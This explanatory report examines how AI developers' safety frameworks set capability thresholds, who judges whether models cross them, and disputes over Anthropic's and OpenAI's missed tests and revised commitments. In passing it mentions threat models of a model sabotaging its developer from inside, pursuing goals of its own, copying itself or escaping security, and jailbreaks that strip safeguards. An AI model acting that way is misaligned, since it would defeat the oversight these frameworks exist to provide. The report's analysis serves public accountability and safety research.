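# When AI companies judge their own safety thresholds: how breaches and revisions are handled

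## How a company sets a safety threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. The developer describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and promises stronger protections for any model that has them. Each described ability is a capability threshold. A safeguard standard is the set of protections due at a threshold, whether against misuse by customers, theft of the model or misbehaviour by the model itself. Well-known examples of safety frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

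All three developers decide for themselves whether a particular model has reached a threshold. This threshold determination controls whether the promised protections take effect. A developer that finds its model below the threshold may release it with ordinary safeguards. If it finds the model above the threshold, it must do extra work before release, and at the highest thresholds it may have to stop development.

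### Where the practice came from

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from outside the companies. Anthropic credits it to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such a policy as specifying what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to continue releasing models, or training more capable ones, until those measures improve. METR described the policies as a first step that companies worried about the risk could take by themselves, but expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain it.

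Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). Perhaps the most notable part, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was the commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outran its safety procedures.

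OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. The company described its estimates of where the levels lay as speculative. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and set them for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

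Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the practice spread to much of the industry. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to explain publicly any later change in their approach.

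Under the commitments, a company may continue with a model past a threshold only if the company itself judges the remaining risk tolerable. Signatories must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking their adherence, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release announcing the commitments, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published frameworks.

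### What a threshold looks like

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly considered what people with a basic science education could achieve with full access to the model and up to a year, but compared this with the online resources of 2023. Some thresholds contain numbers. A model is Critical for self-improvement at OpenAI if, for several months, it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

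These thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help. Nobody can test the biological threshold directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon, so developers test substitutes. OpenAI's biology tests, for instance, cover the kind of information a person would need at five stages from idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. A model can do well on such questions and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory, or do badly and still help, so somebody has to judge how the score relates to the threshold.

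Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, which is called ruling out. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, so uncertainty became a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's version 2 contains no equally general rule, but the company reasoned the same way in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra.

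### One determination, step by step

In a hypothetical case under OpenAI's version 2, the company has trained a model that its staff suspect might be High in biology.

The company must first decide whether the framework applies. It covers any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses that threshold's risks. This includes every new frontier model meant for outside customers. It also includes agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that are a substantial advance, even if only staff use them, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company, makes the final decision.

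OpenAI then runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on the model. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker would look for ways round the refusals. They run it at its highest settings and with the best supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

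Suppose the indicative score is 60% and the model gets 63%. Because OpenAI fixed the indicative score in advance, nobody can raise it to 70% after seeing the result. But OpenAI also chose the tests and the indicative score, and the framework lists neither. An outside reader cannot tell from it whether the indicative score was sensible or whether it has changed since last time.

Staff next write a Capabilities Report for the advisory group, which contains the scores and any observations that should affect how the group reads them. In the invented case, staff might note that the answers to a fifth of the questions are easy to find online. That may be true and worth knowing, but it also gives the group a reason to discount a score of 63%.

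The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. The finding draws on the scores, but OpenAI writes that it also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group has the most discretion at this step, because OpenAI links scores below the indicative line to a finding of "not crossed" but attaches no automatic consequence to a score above it. The group could order a deep dive on the 63% model, and no rule sets how much weight the deep dive should have relative to the original tests. Outside evaluators take part only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

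If the group finds the model High, it receives a second report, on safeguards, and decides whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives examples of suitable protections and ways to measure them, but warns against treating them as a checklist. It also reserves the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer. If the model is Critical, safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what Critical safeguards would be.

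The advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's chair, and its members for one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership. The committee can see the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary", but version 2 does not require the directors to examine any particular determination.

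### Three frameworks side by side

The arrangements differ considerably between companies, and some of the texts have since changed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, and version 3 followed in February 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. That August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Google DeepMind's text is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

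Two terms in the table are specific to Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an external body the company consults on changes to it.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Trust before going ahead | The chief executive or a designee, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board may reverse | An "appropriate governance function", with no further identification |
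| How staff report noncompliance | Anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with protection from retaliation and a route to directors if the report concerns that officer | Through the company's Raising Concerns Policy; OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" | No clause on staff reports; the company assesses its own adherence at least once a year |
| How the text changes | The chief executive and the officer propose, the board approves after consulting the Trust; a public change log | The advisory group recommends, leadership decides; a review at least once a year | A review at least once a year; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" look at the result |
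| What the company must disclose | Summaries of capability and safeguards reports at release; periodic information on noncompliance reports; notice to the US government when a model needs more than baseline protection | For major releases, the tests, the results and the reasons for release, plus safeguards for models above High; redactions allowed | An aim to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

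Anthropic offered the most procedure, but much of it depended on the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helped decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, received complaints about that decision, and interpreted the policy. Where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the officer's or the chief executive's interpretation and aim to clarify the text in the next update. An employee who thought the two had misread a clause could report it, but one of them would still decide what the clause meant. Reports could go to directors only if they concerned the officer's own conduct.

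Under OpenAI's noncompliance clause, any employee can raise a possible violation, and the company will take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report proves sound. The clause does not name an investigator or commit the company to telling the board or the public. Anthropic used the same phrase but also promised to document the action, update the board on substantial cases and periodically publish something about them.

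The rules for changing a threshold matter as much as the rules for judging whether a model has crossed it, because a company can avoid crossing a threshold by changing it. At OpenAI, changes to the framework go through the same process as decisions about models, so the person who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold can also approve a new one, though the board can reverse that approval. Anthropic's chief executive could propose a change but needed the board's approval. Anthropic also promised to publish the new text before it took effect, and some laws now require companies to publish changes.

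Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to assess from outside. The company writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels, but does not say to whom. A staff member at GovAI, a research organisation, complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the governance section does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The company does warn that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

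Outside checks were thin in all three. Anthropic's was the firmest, a commitment to commission a third-party review roughly once a year. That review would cover procedure and leave out "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a Capability Report, and would have no brief to ask whether the report was right. (Version 3 provides for outside review of some risk reports.)

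### Breach, missed evaluation, reinterpretation and revision

When something goes wrong under a framework, people tend to reach for the word "violation". It covers at least four different things.

- A **breach** is doing what the framework in force at the time forbids, or failing to do what it requires. *Invented example: a company must have misuse safeguards running before it releases a High model, and it releases the model in March and turns the safeguards on in April.*
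- A **missed evaluation** is a promised test or report that is late, incomplete or absent. *Invented example: a company promises a full round of tests every six months and runs the second round after nine.*
- A **reinterpretation** is the application of an unchanged text in a way that others dispute. *Invented example: a company that must test "before deployment" argues that a preview for ten thousand paying customers is not yet deployment.*
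- A **revision** is a change to the text itself. *Invented example: the six-month interval between tests becomes a year.*

One event can be several of these at once. Suppose a company's framework includes the sentence "we will test every frontier model before release". The company releases an upgraded model without testing it, explaining that an upgrade is not a new frontier model. Two months later, it adds a line exempting upgrades. If the original promise covered upgrades, this was both a missed evaluation and a breach; otherwise, there was no breach. Critics who think the promise covered upgrades will call the company's explanation a reinterpretation. The added line is a revision, which the company can present as a clarification and its critics as an admission that the old wording covered upgrades.

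Dates can settle the factual part of the disagreement, namely which version of the framework was in force on the day of release and whether anyone had run the tests. The rest is about what "frontier model" means. Under all three frameworks, the company has the final say on how to interpret such a phrase, so the labels can stay in dispute indefinitely.

Whether a missed commitment counts as a breach depends partly on how firmly the company worded it. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its framework that testing and the decision after it should "ideally" be complete within about a month. A company that took three months under that wording would miss the target without breaching the framework. A revision can also follow the proper procedure and still disappoint people who relied on the old text. If a company properly relaxes a requirement on Monday and on Tuesday releases a model that would have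 failed it, the company has not breached the framework in force, but a critic can still say that it went back on its word. A revision can itself be a breach if the company skips the approval or public notice that its framework requires.

### Why companies judge themselves, and the objections

One practical reason for developers to assess their own models is that they have access to them before release, can make versions that do not refuse, and can watch what the models do inside the company. Google DeepMind points out that it can judge whether its models are speeding up AI research partly from its own rate of progress, which no outside tester sees. Developers also employ many of the people who know how to draw out a model's full abilities, but they cannot fully assess every risk themselves. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting,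 and says it will consult the US government on those risks.

The other practical consideration is speed, because tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic gave up having its board approve evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical. OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August 2026 drew on evaluations from the previous few days and a conclusion the company had reached the night before. An outside body with a queue and a formal procedure would have trouble working that fast.

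The first objection is that the company has an interest in the answer. A finding of High brings expensive safeguards and perhaps a later launch, and a finding of Critical may stop development altogether. The executive who makes the finding is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. OpenAI acknowledged such pressures in its 2023 framework, which planned regular safety drills partly to test how the organisation would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". The second objection is that there is no appeal. None of the three frameworks gives an outside researcher, a customer or a government a way to have a determination reopened, and employees can complain only to the company itself.

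The developer's access is a good reason for it to run the tests, but a much weaker reason for it to make the final decision. The people who decide at OpenAI do not run the tests themselves. They read a report, which an outsider with the right clearances could also read. The arguments from speed and secrecy are harder to answer, because an outside reader would need to be available at short notice and to see material that the company guards closely.

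Companies do sometimes make findings against their own interest. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level, and accepted the need for stronger safeguards. This one finding is some evidence that the procedure can work, but outsiders can't tell how many close calls the company decided in its own favor, because they see only the evidence it publishes.

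## Anthropic, 2023 to 2025: late tests and a security standard narrowed before a release

Anthropic has worked under its own framework for longer than any other developer. It issued four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025. The fourth reduced what its stricter security standard required, eight days before the company first released a model under that standard. The policy has since reached version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

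### What version 1.0 promised

Anthropic built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Its models at the time were at ASL-2, the baseline. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

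Anthropic would test for these abilities every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, even during training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the model without any improvements in technique, so a better training method counts as extra compute.

The tests were supposed to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose that level is 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model just under the trigger, at 99 units, would get its next test at four times that, or 396 units, still well short of 600. If the tests trigger only at 300, a model at 299 units could reach 1,196 before anyone tests it again.

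If a test triggered and the ASL-3 protections against theft were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. It could resume if it found the test too cautious, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. Otherwise training would stay paused until the protections were ready. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

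Finally, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any model that needed ASL-3. The definition would include a description of ASL-4 capabilities and "warning sign" evaluations to detect them. Anthropic did not want to specify every future level in 2023, when nobody knew what such models would be like, but it wanted rules in place for whichever model came next.

### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

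On 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published a review of its first year under version 1.0. The company had found four instances where it did not fully meet the letter of the policy.

| What version 1.0 required | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
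| Autonomy tests on a listed set of tasks | Replaced the tasks without updating the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it had to update the policy |
| Tests using the best known ways of drawing out a model's abilities | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Tests designed with a sixfold margin | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish the margin | Dropped the sixfold figure |

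Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for the late tests, since little can change in three days and the company reported that its staff had used the time to improve the tests. But a three-day delay is a weak reason for doubling the interval between tests. The changelog in Anthropic's version 2.0 gives a better reason: under the quarterly schedule, teams had to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The longer interval meant that a model could improve for twice as long between rounds of testing, unless its effective compute grew fourfold first.

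Replacing the tasks is the weakest case for a breach. In version 1.0, Anthropic had described the five tasks, which included planting a backdoor in an open model, as placeholders that would almost certainly change. But it had also defined the ASL-3 threshold by reference to that list, so changing the tasks arguably changed the threshold.

The gaps in technique matter more, because a tester who leaves out chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N can underestimate what a model can do. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N means taking several attempts and keeping the best. Both were simple and well known by 2024. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and it had recorded the gaps in its internal Capability Report. It did not publish which tests had these gaps, so outsiders cannot check its judgement of the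 risk.

The missing margin undermined the testing schedule, because a fourfold interval between tests is safe only if the tests trigger early enough. Anthropic answered that nobody could yet predict such margins confidently, and that capabilities were improving smoothly enough for rough predictions to suffice. That may well have been right, but it also means that in 2023 the company had promised something it did not know how to deliver.

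To Anthropic's credit, it found these lapses itself and published them. Version 1.0 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report deficiencies to the board each quarter, but it did not require the company to tell the public. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that the policy needed more flexibility.

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that succeeded at half of the autonomy tasks would have needed ASL-3 protections. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically bring stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the level of autonomy it had first considered called for ASL-3. It replaced the old threshold with one for AI systems that could do AI research.

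### Version 2.1 and the promise to define ASL-4

In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, called CBRN-4. The existing threshold, now called CBRN-3, concerned help for people with a basic science education. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme.

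Anthropic also split its AI research threshold in two. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It reaches AI R&D-5 if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic defined as achieving two average years of growth in effective compute in one year. The company estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, by multiplying 4.2 for extra computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

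Anthropic presented the update as a clarification, but the split relaxed the security expectation for AI R&D-4. In version 2.0, Anthropic had required at least ASL-3 security for either kind of research ability and expected to need enough to stop theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". After the split, that expectation applied only to AI R&D-5. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

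In the last entry in the changelog of version 2.1, which concerned ASL-4, Anthropic said it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

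Seven weeks later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), an article in the AI politics newsletter Obsolete, reported the same day that the company had gone back on its 2023 promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the policy lacked.

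Each side was partly right. CBRN-4 was in the policy before the release, so Anthropic had described at least one ability that would require ASL-4. It must also have had some way to test for such abilities, because it announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. But it had once promised to set out those tests in the policy beforehand, and it had not done so. Anthropic wrote only that it planned to add more information about the ASL-4 safeguards later.

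The release may not have triggered the promise at all. When *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, since it had never determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. That is a fair point about the promise's wording, but it barely addresses its purpose, which was to have the next level ready in time.

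Anthropic did not breach the text in force on 22 May, because it had removed the promise in March. A stronger criticism is that it gave poor notice of the removal. The company's updates page for March mentions the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced. Anthropic recorded the removal in a changelog at the back of a PDF, which far fewer people are likely to read. Obsolete at first missed the changelog entry, and later amended its article to say that a document linked from the updates page discussed the change.

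### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3 without a finding

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, though it did not conclude that the model had. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the substitute tests for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who red-teamed Opus 4 reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold.

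Because Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4, its policy required ASL-3 anyway. Anthropic had anticipated in a footnote to the policy that a model might spend a substantial period neither demonstrably close to a threshold nor clearly far from it. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted them ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the lower standard was enough.

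Anthropic trained separate models, called Constitutional Classifiers, to watch conversations as they happened and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's defences. The company also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, copying them out would take a long time, giving Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

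Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, looked back on the decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). More than nine months of work, including a large randomised trial, had not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. But he believed that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The precautionary rule therefore led Anthropic to build protections that took a lot of work, even though the evidence could not have supported a positive finding. That is a success for the framework, though Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

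### The insider exclusion

Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal its model weights. The standard covered criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which changed only a footnote about employees.

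In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to guard against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one promised to guard against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defined sophisticated insiders, regardless of skill, as those who have persistent access or "can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights". As of 14 May, Anthropic no longer had to guard against an engineer with such access who decided to steal and sell the weights without a foreign government's involvement.

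Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. It said the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. At AI R&D-4, it argued, the danger is mostly that a model will sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

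The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after the release, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He welcomed the new protections but wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies are supposed to work. He doubted that the change was minor, since Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could get the access in question. He also pointed out that outside criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that is not secure against its own engineers may not be secure against organised crime, which the standard still covered.

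### A correction, or a lower bar?

On a charitable reading, the old standard was unworkable, and Anthropic cleared up a confusion and dropped a requirement it should never have set. Engineers who run a model need access to the machines it runs on, and it is extremely hard to stop all of them from ever taking a copy. Karnofsky's account supports this reading. He says some staff had believed that ASL-3 meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thought was "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having", while others had always understood the standard to be lower.

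The same passage is also the best evidence for the less charitable reading. If Anthropic could not realistically have met the stricter goal by 22 May, it would have had to delay the release, find equally strong interim measures or change the text. Its published reasons were all about the threat, not feasibility. Karnofsky also thought that Anthropic probably met the lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data, one of its main security projects. And the company had revised the policy only six weeks earlier without changing the old footnote.

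These readings are compatible. The old standard was probably too demanding for the danger that Opus 4 posed, and Anthropic probably changed it when it did because the release was close. A company may also understand a risk better as the risk gets closer, so a late change can be honest. The stated reason is fairly convincing for biological weapons, where a single thief adds little to the danger from a jailbreak that thousands of people could use. It is weaker for AI research, because a stolen model that can do a researcher's work would help a less careful developer catch up.

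It is harder to tell whether Anthropic was in breach before 14 May. Once it concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3, it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard or use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it reached that conclusion in early May, its controls did not satisfy the old footnote, and it had no such measures in place, it broke the policy for some days. If it reached the conclusion after 14 May, it did not. The activation report gives no date for the conclusion. According to the report, any employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a written justification and a second person's approval. These requirements make theft by one engineer harder, but the report does not assess whether they would have met the old standard.

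### Who counts as an insider

The new wording caused a second dispute in November 2025. Anthropic's models also run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order staff to extract the weights from machines in the company's buildings. Since Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, concluded that it was probably in breach. He objected that the policy did not describe what Anthropic was doing, though he did not think the arrangement especially reckless.

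Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where its models ran, with no exceptions for cloud providers. Karnofsky instead answered that the May update had put this threat out of scope, because people at a partner company could be insiders too. Habryka had asked a number of people, who all took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading expanded the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000.

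Karnofsky disputed the numbers. He had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, a much wider category. He wrote that even after asking around, he was not sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. Under his narrower reading, Habryka's objection would apply again, because a data-centre manager without authorised access to the weights would fall outside the exclusion and Anthropic would still have to guard against them.

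Part of the disagreement was technical. One participant pointed out that Amazon's servers give its staff no way to read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The reply was that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

This dispute was about reinterpreting the policy, on which the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive had the last word. Karnofsky, who held neither post, said he would push for clearer wording in the next version and that the episode had made him doubt whether the policy should contain so much specific detail. Three months later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause.

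## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite, and models released without a safety report

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Anthropic had revised its policy piece by piece, but OpenAI changed much of its framework at once, including which dangers it tracked and what it had to show before releasing a dangerous model. In the same week, it released its GPT-4.1 model without a safety report. Critics later found that the "Pro" versions of some of its strongest models also lacked their own reports.

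### What version 2 changed

Version 2 divides capabilities into tracked categories, which have High and Critical thresholds, and research categories, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

| | December 2023 | Version 2 | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical only | It had not used the lower two in practice |
| Persuasion | A tracked category | Outside the framework | It does not meet the criteria for tracking, and many of the problems need society-wide solutions |
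| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, together with chemical and biological weapons | A research category | Nuclear work needs scarce materials and classified knowledge, so OpenAI cannot fully study it alone |
| Model autonomy | One tracked category | AI self-improvement stays tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication become research categories | Self-improvement is a distinct danger with its own tests; OpenAI's accounts of how the others cause harm are not yet mature |
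| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled | Before release, and during development if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk at that stage | Releases are more frequent and models improve with less extra training, so testing has to scale |
| Limits on release | Only if the risk left after safeguards is medium or lower | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed way to judge safeguards |
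| Limits on development | Only if the risk left after safeguards is high or lower | A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and work halts until OpenAI has specified them | Critical abilities could create new kinds of threat, whether or not OpenAI releases the model |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority | Continuous attacks on its own safeguards are a more durable approach |

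OpenAI's release rule changed less than it appears to have. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, after previously ruling out anything above medium risk. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model that scored high without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its score to medium, and it suggested that limiting access to trusted customers might be enough.

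The bigger change is in how OpenAI judges safeguards. Under the 2023 text, it would run the same capability tests with and without them. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of dangerous biology questions, but only 5% once OpenAI has trained it to refuse. The 5% score doesn't reflect that a user who finds a working jailbreak gets the 80% model back. In version 2, OpenAI instead assesses how robust each safeguard is, for example by having experts attack it and recording what resources they needed to succeed. Even *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly critical review, counts this as an improvement. It also complains, rightly, that the new standard is vague. OpenAI had previously defined "medium" in each category, but it has not said how much risk may remain once safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised it.

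OpenAI also changed some thresholds. In 2023, a model was Critical for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, escape past current security, or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI's example of such research was finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 raises the research threshold to a "superhuman research-scientist agent", with the fivefold speed-up in progress as a lagging indicator.

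That indicator is only a backstop, and the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it would come very late. In OpenAI's own example, a new generation of models takes four weeks. If the company waits three months to confirm that the pace has lasted, it will have built about three more generations by the time it finds that it has crossed the threshold.

Version 2 made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach. The 2023 definition required a model to find and exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects", while the new one requires this only in many hardened, real-world critical systems. OpenAI's Astra model met the new definition in September 2026.

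### Changes missing from the change log

OpenAI's change log omits several of these changes: the end of testing at each doubling of effective compute, the end of the requirement that the safety team report to the board monthly, and the removal of the 2023 promise that qualified, independent third parties would audit test results. Removing that promise left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion.

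Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed another omission. In 2023, the company promised to test models it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, because an attacker might do the same. Version 2 of the framework calls for testing a model that rarely refuses, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Goldman and Kahn quote Adler accusing the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

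According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had never kept either the audit promise or the one about fine-tuned models. The review doesn't set out its evidence. If it is right, OpenAI was breaching the 2023 text and ended the breach by deleting the promises. Adler thought it better to remove a commitment than to leave it in place and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. A line in the change log would have been enough.

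Decision-making changed much less, because the chief executive already had the final say in 2023. That may be why Constantin, reporting on the latest rewrite in August 2026, said most of the framework dated from December 2023.

### Why persuasion left the framework

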